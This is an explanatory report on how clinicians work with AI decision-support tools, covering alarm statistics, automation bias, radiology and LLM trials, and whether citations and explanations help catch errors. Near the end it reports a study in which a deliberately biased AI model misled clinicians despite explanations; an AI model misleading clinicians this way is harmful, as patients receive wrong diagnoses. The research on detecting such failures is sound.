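# How clinicians and AI decision-support tools work together, and how design, guidelines and regulation might improve it

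## What are AI decision-support tools, and how do clinicians use them?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations to help with decisions about care. Its output ranges from vaccination reminders to proposed diagnoses or courses of treatment. The clinician, who may be a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other licensed professional, usually makes the final decision.

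*Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a British white paper on how AI decision-support tools affect the clinicians who use them, traces the tools back to the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s. Those systems applied if-then rules that their builders had drawn from human experts. Since about 2000, developers have turned to machine learning, in which a model trained on past cases picks up statistical patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. The large language model (LLM), a recent product of that work, is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language.

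### Three tools

The drug-interaction alert is probably the easiest to picture. For example, a doctor might prescribe a non-selective beta-blocker, a heart drug that can tighten the airways, to a patient whose record lists asthma. The software compares the prescription with the record and a reference source on the drug, finds the conflict and shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. This doesn't require machine learning, because a good table of known conflicts is enough. The asthma case is one of dozens in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains which of these products it regulates as medical devices.

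Computer-aided detection software analyses an image instead of a patient's record. It marks possible lesions on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the radiologist looks at those places and decides whether the woman needs further tests. The marks alone do not show why the software marked those places.

An LLM can work from a plain-language description of a patient. For example, a doctor can type in that a 70-year-old has fever, confusion and low blood pressure, add the laboratory values, and get back a list of conditions that could explain them, perhaps with the most likely first. Doctors call this list a differential diagnosis. They have always made their own, and can now compare it with the LLM's.

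Some of these tools are easier for clinicians to check than others. A doctor can check a drug-interaction alert in a minute by looking up the interaction. A radiologist can re-examine a spot the software marked, but the second look relies on the same eyes and training as the first. A list of possible diagnoses may take days of tests to confirm, and nothing on the screen shows whether a condition is missing from it. The tools also differ in legal status. The FDA treats software that analyses medical images as a device but excludes many interaction alerts from that category.

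*Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* divides the help these tools give more finely, into alerting, interpreting, critiquing, assisting, diagnosing and managing. But when deciding how a clinician and a tool should work together, it matters more which of them does each part of the job.

### Who gathers the data, who concludes, who acts

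Sepsis, for example, is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to catch early. With a *conventional* tool, a clinician supplies the patient's temperature, pulse and blood results, the tool returns a statement such as a risk score, and the clinician decides what to do. An *integrative* tool requests and collects the data on its own, presents the result to the clinician and writes it into the patient's record, but the clinician still decides on treatment. A *fully automated* tool would gather the data, reach a conclusion and start treatment without any clinician taking part in that patient's decision.

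The same function can fall on either side of the first distinction. The FDA's examples include a program that checks for conflicts between drugs whose names a clinician types in, and another that checks for conflicts using the patient's own information. The second is more convenient, but it may make errors in the data harder to notice. A clinician who has just typed in a temperature may notice that it looks like a mistake, while one who receives a finished score may never have seen the temperature. Once the score is in the record, the next clinician on shift may read it as another finding about the patient.

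The typology leaves out how far a tool goes in telling the clinician what to do. Lawton and colleagues describe a range from tools that only present relevant information, to tools that give a risk score, to tools that recommend a particular treatment. They say the last design is the most common. The tool calculates a course of action, and the clinician talks to the patient and then accepts or rejects it. Lawton and colleagues think developers have settled on this design too quickly.

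To compare designs, researchers built six versions of a mock tool that only appeared to be a working AI, and had practising specialists use them in simulated consultations with actors as patients. The specialists had to decide whether to move a patient with diabetes to insulin, or whether to advise a caesarean section. In one design the researchers assessed, the tool deals with the patient directly, outside the consulting room, and the clinician approves or vetoes the outcome later. The clinician formally has the final say but in practice may do little more than sign off, so "the clinician decides" can describe very different arrangements.

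### How often an alarm is right

Three numbers describe how well a tool that raises alarms performs. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of its alarms that are correct, which is what a clinician looking at an alarm wants to know.

If 20 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 16 of those 20. It would also flag 10% of the other 980, causing 98 false alarms.

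| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

So 16 of 114 alarms are right, a positive predictive value of about 14%. Many people find this surprisingly low for a tool with such respectable figures. The cause is the rarity of the condition: 10% of a very large group outnumbers 80% of a very small one. In general,

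positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 2%. Move the same tool to a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and it raises 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, so that two alarms in three are right. The software has not changed at all. A hospital therefore cannot read the value of an alarm off the manufacturer's sensitivity and specificity without knowing its own patients.

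An alarm that is right 14% of the time is still useful. A patient's chance of having sepsis is 2% before the alarm and 14% after it, which is enough to justify checking the patient but not to conclude that they have sepsis. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only 4 of the 886 unflagged patients, or about one in 220, have sepsis.

Overall accuracy is the least helpful measure here. The tool classifies 898 of the 1,000 patients correctly, just under 90%, but a tool that never raised an alarm would be right for 98% of them while missing every case.

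Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A typical tool computes a score and sounds an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the four missed patients but add more false alarms to the 98. Choosing the threshold requires judging how bad a missed case is compared with a wasted visit to the bedside, which no statistic can determine.

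### Relying too much and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The FDA says it can lead to two kinds of error. Clinicians make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for instance by treating one of the 98 falsely flagged patients for sepsis. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because nothing prompted them to, for instance by overlooking one of the four patients the tool missed.

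*Under-reliance* means giving too little weight to a tool's correct advice, as when a doctor dismisses one of the 16 true alarms. Some researchers call it automation neglect or algorithm aversion. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

That last definition is hard to satisfy because the alarms all look alike. A doctor who dismissed all 114 alarms would be right about 98 of them but would fail the 16 patients whom the tool had caught. A doctor who treated every flagged patient would help those 16 but give 98 others drugs they did not need. Neither doctor is relying on the tool appropriately, and no fixed level of trust would solve the problem. To tell good alarms from bad ones, the doctor needs information from outside the alarm, such as the patient's appearance, the history or a repeat blood test. If that information does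 separate the two, the clinician and tool together can perform better than either alone, which researchers call *complementarity*.

### How many clinicians use them

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional association of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. According to its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of respondents had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. Another 9% were unsure which applications their practice offered, and the AMA added them to reach 81% for "any awareness or use". O'Reilly (2026) calls the 81% a use rate in the association's own news report, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. The 72% figure is the better one to cite, though it is self-reported and comes from doctors who chose to take part.

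Much of this use is not decision support. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% two years earlier. The boundary is blurry, though. A summary of research on blood thinners may be background reading, but it becomes decision support when a doctor asks for it because of a particular patient.

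The second situation appears to be common, judging by usage logs from OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions from medical journals and guidelines. In October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published a study of how about 950,000 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used the platform. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Over the same period, the average active user went from asking 18 questions a month to 39.5, or more than one a day, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* About 52% of physicians' questions concerned clinical decisions, with treatment and management making up 33% of the total and diagnosis 14%.

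Clinicians often ask questions outside their own specialty. About 70% of surgeons' questions dealt with non-surgical topics, and 73% of anaesthesiologists' questions fell outside anaesthesiology. This is a sensible use of a reference tool, but it means the person reading the answer is often less able to spot a mistake than a specialist would be. Clinicians with under ten years in practice asked 43.4 questions a month, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty or more.

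The study has several limits. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, although it did not fund the work, and the researchers used an LLM to sort the questions by purpose. The question log also does not record what clinicians did with the answers or how patients fared. Growth has evidently continued since June. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), an Italian newspaper column, reports more than 42 million questions in October. It also says the company left the European Union and the United Kingdom this year, citing the EU's AI Act, so the American numbers do not apply to Europe.

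Worldwide figures are lower. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026, and 49% said they used an AI tool for work, according to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. Among those users, 56% frequently or always used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, while 34% used tools made for clinical work that often, up from 22% a year earlier.

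Only 37% of all respondents called AI tools trustworthy. The share was 19% in the United States and 21% in the United Kingdom. Doctors can use these tools heavily without trusting them if they check the output, but busy clinicians may not do so.

### Where advice on the pairing comes from

In the AMA survey, 92% of doctors were interested in more training on AI. They ranked clear rules on liability first among seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI. The advice available to them comes from the theory of knowledge, practice guidelines and law, which serve different purposes.

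Philosophers working on the theory of knowledge, which concerns when a belief is justified, try to establish good grounds for believing a tool's output, even when nobody can follow how the tool produced it. Professional bodies and hospitals write practice guidelines to help make care competent and consistent. These guidelines cover which tools to adopt, how to train staff, and what to do when a clinician and a tool disagree. Law is meant to keep unsafe products away from patients and to ensure that someone is held responsible when a patient is harmed.

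A single sepsis alarm raises all of these concerns. The philosophical question is what a doctor may reasonably believe when the alarm is right one time in seven. The hospital has to decide how soon somebody must go to the bedside. If the doctor stays away and the patient turns out to be one of the 16, a court may have to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the company that sold the software is at fault.

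## When does a clinician with AI do better than either alone?

A clinician working with an AI tool can do better than either alone only if the two make different mistakes and the clinician can often tell which one is wrong when they disagree. A small calculation shows how much each condition matters.

Suppose a clinician and an AI separately answer a yes-or-no question about the same 100 patients, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The clinician gets 20 wrong and the AI gets 10 wrong. If their errors are independent, the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases the clinician gets wrong than on any others. It therefore gets a tenth of those 20 cases wrong, so both are wrong on 2 patients.

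| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two agree in 74 cases. In 2 of those they agree on the wrong answer, and nothing alerts the clinician. They disagree in the other 26, and the AI is right in 18 of them. If the clinician makes the final decision and reconsiders only when the two disagree, the number of correct decisions is

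72 + 18*a* + 8*r*,

where *a* is the share of right advice that the clinician adopts against their own wrong view, and *r* is the share of wrong advice that they resist.

A clinician who ignores the tool has *a* = 0 and *r* = 1 and scores 80. Tossing a coin at every disagreement gives 85, always deferring to the AI gives 90, and perfect choice gives 98. Complementarity therefore requires a score above 90. A clinician who adopts half of the right advice scores at most 89 (72 + 9 + 8), even if they catch all of the AI's errors. One who adopts 90% of it needs to catch only about a quarter of the AI's errors to score above 90.

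As with the sepsis alarms, no fixed level of trust is enough for a clinician with AI to do better than the AI alone. A clinician who accepts the same share *p* of the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong scores 80 + 10*p*, which never exceeds the AI's own score of 90.

### When the errors overlap

The assumption that the clinician and the AI err independently was generous. If both err in the same *s* of the 100 cases, the score becomes (70 + *s*) + (20 − *s*)*a* + (10 − *s*)*r*, and its ceiling is 100 − *s*. If all 10 of the AI's errors are among the clinician's 20, the AI is right in every disagreement and the score is 80 + 10*a*. The clinician can then reach the ceiling of 90 only by deferring every time, which gives the same score as the AI alone.

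Clinicians' and AI tools' errors tend to overlap less when the clinician knows something the tool doesn't than when both work from the same evidence. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a dermatology study in which clinicians clearly outperformed a leading AI by using the patient's history and other cues missing from the images. It also cites studies of written diagnostic cases in which groups of humans and LLMs did better than either humans or LLMs alone, because human and LLM errors were only weakly correlated. However, those groups pooled many opinions, which is a different task from that of a single doctor whose judgment conflicts with a tool's output.

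### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The most detailed test of a single clinician with a single tool comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford.

Each radiologist read X-rays in four conditions: with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The largest group, of 159 radiologists, never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

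The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding, using only the image. The radiologists knew this, had seen 50 examples of its output, and had to pass a comprehension test before starting. They then gave their own probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers by asking five experienced chest radiologists to read every case. They counted a finding as present if the average of the radiologists' probabilities was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with a panel of experts. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

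On these, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure, was 0.85. The AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading gave an AUC of 0.88, so pairing the two could improve on the AI alone, but only slightly.

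Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, and it slowed them by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing the average distance between their probability estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%.

When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to them. Assistance made little difference on average because its gains and losses roughly cancelled out. It helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist had already been confident that nothing was there.

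### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern by two mistakes, and under-reliance is only one of them. They modelled a radiologist's final belief as

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (weight of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading),

where the odds are the probability of the finding divided by the probability of its absence. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to what they already know. In the model that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists gave their own reading nearly its full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter of what it deserved.

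Giving the AI's prediction too little weight cannot by itself explain why the AI sometimes made the radiologists perform worse. Someone who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, so they gain less than they could but do not lose. Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a second mistake, which is that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

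An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow on the X-ray puts the probability at 50%. The AI gives 30%. The AI probably based its estimate on the same shadow, which the radiologist has already counted, and treated it as weaker evidence. That is a reason for the radiologist to go below 50%. But a radiologist who compared the AI's 30% with the 10% base rate, and took it as independent evidence for the condition, would go up to 79%. With *b* at 0.26, the radiologist goes up to about 59%. Giving the AI too little weight makes the error smaller here, but the radiologist still moves in the wrong direction.

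The data fit this account fairly well. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, while a correct reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the radiologists' unassisted readings by how someone who made the second mistake should fare with the AI's help:

| Predicted effect of the AI | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the panel's verdict |
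|---|---|---|
| Better | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
| Could go either way | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| Worse | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

These effects come to almost exactly zero when weighted by their shares. The fitted model gets the direction of the effects right but understates their size, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. The explanation is plausible, but the null result on average accuracy is better supported.

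It also matters which mistake a hospital tries to fix. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would raise *b*, the weight they give its prediction. But if they still counted evidence twice when both they and the AI had seen it, some of their errors would get larger. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these habits can be corrected, most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

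### Which radiologists gained

The AI's average effect on the radiologists' performance was roughly zero, but about 48% of them did better with it and many others did worse. A hospital would like to know in advance which radiologists the AI will help and which it will hinder.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined how AI affected 140 of the same radiologists, this time across 15 findings. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the expert panel's, on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase, while unassisted errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from a 5.6-point decrease in error to an 8.9-point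 increase.

Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest radiology, nor having used AI tools before predicted which radiologists gained from AI assistance. More surprisingly, weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

Regression to the mean may have led other researchers to believe that weaker radiologists benefit more from AI. A radiologist who has a run of bad luck on unassisted cases will look weak, and will probably do better next time with or without AI. If researchers use the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, weak radiologists will seem to benefit from the tool. Yu and colleagues found a strong correlation between skill and improvement when they deliberately used the same cases for both, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases.

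The AI's accuracy did matter. Assistance reduced the radiologists' error by about 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, but increased it by almost 17 points when the AI was off by more than 80. Such large misses were rare (371 readings, against some 176,000 in the accurate group), but the increase in error shows that radiologists could not reliably spot them. Overestimates by the AI also did more harm than underestimates of the same size.

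Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration, measured as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and their accuracy. Someone who is 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time has no gap. Radiologists gained more from the AI if they were less accurate than others with similar calibration, or better calibrated than others with similar accuracy. A difference of one standard deviation in either trait was associated with a difference of roughly half a percentage point or a little more in improvement with AI, compared with an average improvement of 0.5 points, from 90.1% to 90.6% of findings correct.

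This makes sense in terms of *a* and *r*. A radiologist who makes many errors has more correct advice to adopt, and one who knows when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to adopt it. But these are correlations, and neither is statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists that Martin built to resemble Yu and colleagues' sample. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular radiologist will benefit should probably do what Yu and colleagues suggest, and measure that radiologist's performance with and without the tool on cases like its own.

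### Doctors with large language models

In an early LLM trial in 2024, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to work through diagnostic cases with conventional resources or with access to GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, yet GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who were using it. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

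*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this trial and those that followed. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues, on how to manage patients after diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 did score higher than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not reliably beat the model alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared putting the AI's assessment before the doctor's with putting it after. Both orders led to better results than conventional resources, but again neither showed a clear advantage over the AI alone.

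Better models may make this pattern more common. Suppose the AI in the 100-patient example now errs in only 2 cases instead of 10, still independently of the clinician. The pair must then get more than 98 right to beat the AI. Even if the clinician catches all of the AI's mistakes, they must also adopt at least 92% of its right advice, compared with 56% for the weaker AI. So the pair's score can rise with each new model while complementarity becomes harder to achieve. This holds only for questions that the AI can answer from the information it has.

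### What the pooled studies show

Much of the confusion about whether AI "helps" clinicians comes from comparing the clinician-AI pair with different baselines. In the original example, the pair beats the clinician alone with any score above 80, but complementarity requires a score above 90, which beats the AI alone too. Researchers could accurately report a benefit at 86, even though patients would have done better if the clinician had always deferred to the AI.

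Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, and compared the pair with the clinician alone and with the AI alone. According to Qian's summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the pair outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected.

Two 2026 meta-analyses, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, cover clinicians who use LLMs. Bokov and colleagues report that the assisted clinicians did better on average than clinicians without an LLM on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, so one pooled figure would be a poor guide for any particular hospital. Bokov and colleagues also describe the risks of bias and publication bias as substantial. Publication bias, in which favourable results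 are more likely to be published, usually inflates the average.

Clinicians with AI do not always do better than clinicians alone. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional breast X-rays, found that AI assistance did not significantly improve the performance of either junior or senior radiologists on any measure.

Based on these studies, a good tool will probably improve the average clinician's answers on test cases, but there is much less reason to expect a clinician using the tool to do better than the tool alone.

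### What test cases leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people whose answers could not affect the patients they were asked about. This is a less serious problem for the radiology experiment, because its participants do not seem to have been careless. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

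A bigger problem is that in a written case, somebody has already examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided which details to include. The doctor and the LLM read the same text, so the doctor loses the advantage of being in the room with the patient. This probably makes their errors overlap more than they would in practice, and so understates what the doctor could add. It may also overstate how well the LLM would perform in practice. Bokov and colleagues cite a study of 2,400 real cases by Hager and colleagues, which also tested whether models could gather information, interpret laboratory results and follow treatment guidelines. Strong diagnostic accuracy did not guarantee that a model could do these other tasks.

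Test cases are often unusually difficult as well. Many LLM studies use puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and few patients on an ordinary ward resemble them. All the numbers in the formula depend on the mix of cases, just as the value of a sepsis alarm depends on how many patients have sepsis. A clinician and AI that do well together on rare diseases could do worse on routine pneumonia, or the other way round.

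The formula also gives every error the same weight. In the radiology experiment, the participants' recommendations implied that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed finding, so two pairs with the same score could differ in how much harm they do. The "right answer" was the opinion of five experts, so a radiologist who saw a finding that all five missed would be marked wrong. Agarwal and colleagues defend the panel by arguing that many chest conditions have no definitive test, and that doctors tend to order such tests only for patients they already suspect of having the condition. The main results also held under several other definitions of the right answer.

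A study that lasts a few sessions cannot show how clinicians change over time. Li and colleagues complain that most research looks at a single point in time, and that there are too few prospective trials across several hospitals. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned how good the tool was, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. We can't tell which from the rejection rate alone, because it falls whether clinicians accept more correct advice or more incorrect advice.

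## Why do clinicians accept wrong advice and reject right advice?

Researchers can separate justified trust from over-reliance only if they know which advice was wrong. Some plant errors in the advice, while others use cases with known answers and record what clinicians do when the tool is wrong. In these experiments, clinicians accept wrong advice and reject right advice, often in the same session. Features meant to help them catch errors, such as citations, can also make them accept more of the tool's advice, whether right or wrong.

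### Errors of commission and omission

A clinician makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that software had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners.

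Dratsch and colleagues measured the same kind of error in breast imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers their study the clearest experimental estimate. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

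| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are enormous, but the AI was imaginary, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong on 12 cases in 40.

Errors of omission are harder to study because most experiments give the clinician advice on every case, so researchers can't see what clinicians overlook when a tool gives none. The usual explanation for these errors comes from aviation research, in which Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

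An LLM can omit a condition from its list of possible diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. They base this on earlier research into how people judge branching diagrams of possible faults, and did not test it directly.

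### Why clinicians stop checking, and why they stick to their own view

A clinician who checked every suggestion from scratch would save little time by using the tool. Clinicians also have limited attention, and accepting a plausible answer takes less of it than looking for reasons to doubt it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an automated answer when it is harder to verify. A list of possible diagnoses would therefore be riskier than a drug-interaction alert, because the list is harder to verify.

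Time pressure and fatigue are plausible causes too, but doctors also accept wrong advice when they have plenty of time. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit for their radiologists, yet those who saw a ranked list of diagnoses still gave the LLM's first choice as their own answer in most cases where that choice was wrong.

Fluent wording may increase over-reliance, because an LLM can write just as confidently when it is wrong. Of the 22 health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 worried about such errors. One surgeon said that you can usually hear when a junior doctor is unsure, while an AI's answer may give no such warning. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested the effect of wording directly. Over-reliance can also occur without fluent wording, as in the mammogram study, where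 the wrong suggestions were only categories on a scale.

Under-reliance has a different explanation, which psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. People taking advice usually give too much weight to their own view. On average they move only about a third of the way from their first estimate towards the adviser's, according to *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment moved only about 18% of the way towards the AI's estimate. One proposed reason is that people know why they hold their own opinion but can't see the adviser's reasons. People who have not yet formed an estimate when they receive advice end up closer to it.

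People also become more reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even if they have seen it outperform a human. But in other experiments, people followed advice more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. Ammeling and colleagues warn that many advice-taking studies asked students to do things like guess the number of coins in a glass, so the one-third figure may not apply to doctors.

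The 2024 GPT-4 trial is consistent with under-reliance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, compared with doctors who had no access to the model, doctors with access scored two points higher and the model alone scored 16 points higher.

The same doctor could plausibly over-rely on a tool in one case and under-rely on it in the next, depending on whether they already have a diagnosis in mind. If they don't, they have little to weigh against a confident answer, but once they do, they have a reason to dismiss a different diagnosis.

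### Citations and the study of 46 physicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of mistake in the same doctors. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, uses an LLM to answer from what it finds, and cites the passages used. The LLM was Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers.

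Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

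When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept their own answer in 31 of 48 (65%). These two rates are *a* and *r* from the 100-patient example. They changed a great deal depending on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | Right advice adopted (*a*) | Wrong advice resisted (*r*) |
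|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supporting citation | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

No source could truly have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often mistook a passage about the right disease or drug for evidence that the answer was correct.

The formula for the 100-patient example, 72 + 18*a* + 8*r*, shows what happens when both rates change at once. This is only an illustration, because the example's mix of cases is invented:

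- without a supporting citation, 72 + (18 × 0.34) + (8 × 0.92) ≈ 85
- with a supporting citation, 72 + (18 × 0.77) + (8 × 0.35) ≈ 89

With a supporting citation, the clinician diagnoses about three more patients correctly, but the kinds of errors also change. Without the citation, the clinician rejects right advice for about 12 patients and follows wrong advice for fewer than one. With it, they reject right advice for about four and follow wrong advice for about five. The clinician would have diagnosed those five correctly without the tool. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see the improvement but miss these errors. Most researchers would miss them too, since a review that Chanda and colleagues cite found that over 95% of 519 studies of LLMs in healthcare used accuracy as their main measure.

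The citations were a useful signal, and the physicians had reason to consider them. Among cases where either the physician's answer or CORA's was correct, but not both, CORA's was correct in 121 of 144 (84%) when the physician saw a supporting citation, compared with 50 of 75 (67%) when they saw none. However, the physicians were too ready to accept CORA's answer when the citation was misleading.

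Despite the paper's title, these physicians lost more correct answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance. They rejected right advice 61 times and accepted wrong advice 17 times. The counts also imply that CORA alone answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it.

The 35% figure is based on only 23 decisions, with a margin of error from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations, so they can't show that citations caused the physicians to switch. A physician who found a wrong answer persuasive may have rated its citation as supportive for that reason. The study had no group that only looked at each question a second time, so some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking again.

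### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Developers often add explanations to a tool's output so that clinicians can see when it is wrong. The best-known early test of this approach had discouraging results. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They asked them whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. According to the medical magazine The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

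Jabbour and colleagues found that a standard AI with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points over their unaided baseline. An AI that had been deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the loss. The explanations should have made the bias easy to spot. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

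Most later researchers agree that explanations are an unreliable safeguard. Bokov and colleagues cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI, made radiologists defer faster to both right and wrong diagnoses. They also cite a study in which citations, even random ones, increased non-experts' trust in an LLM's answers.

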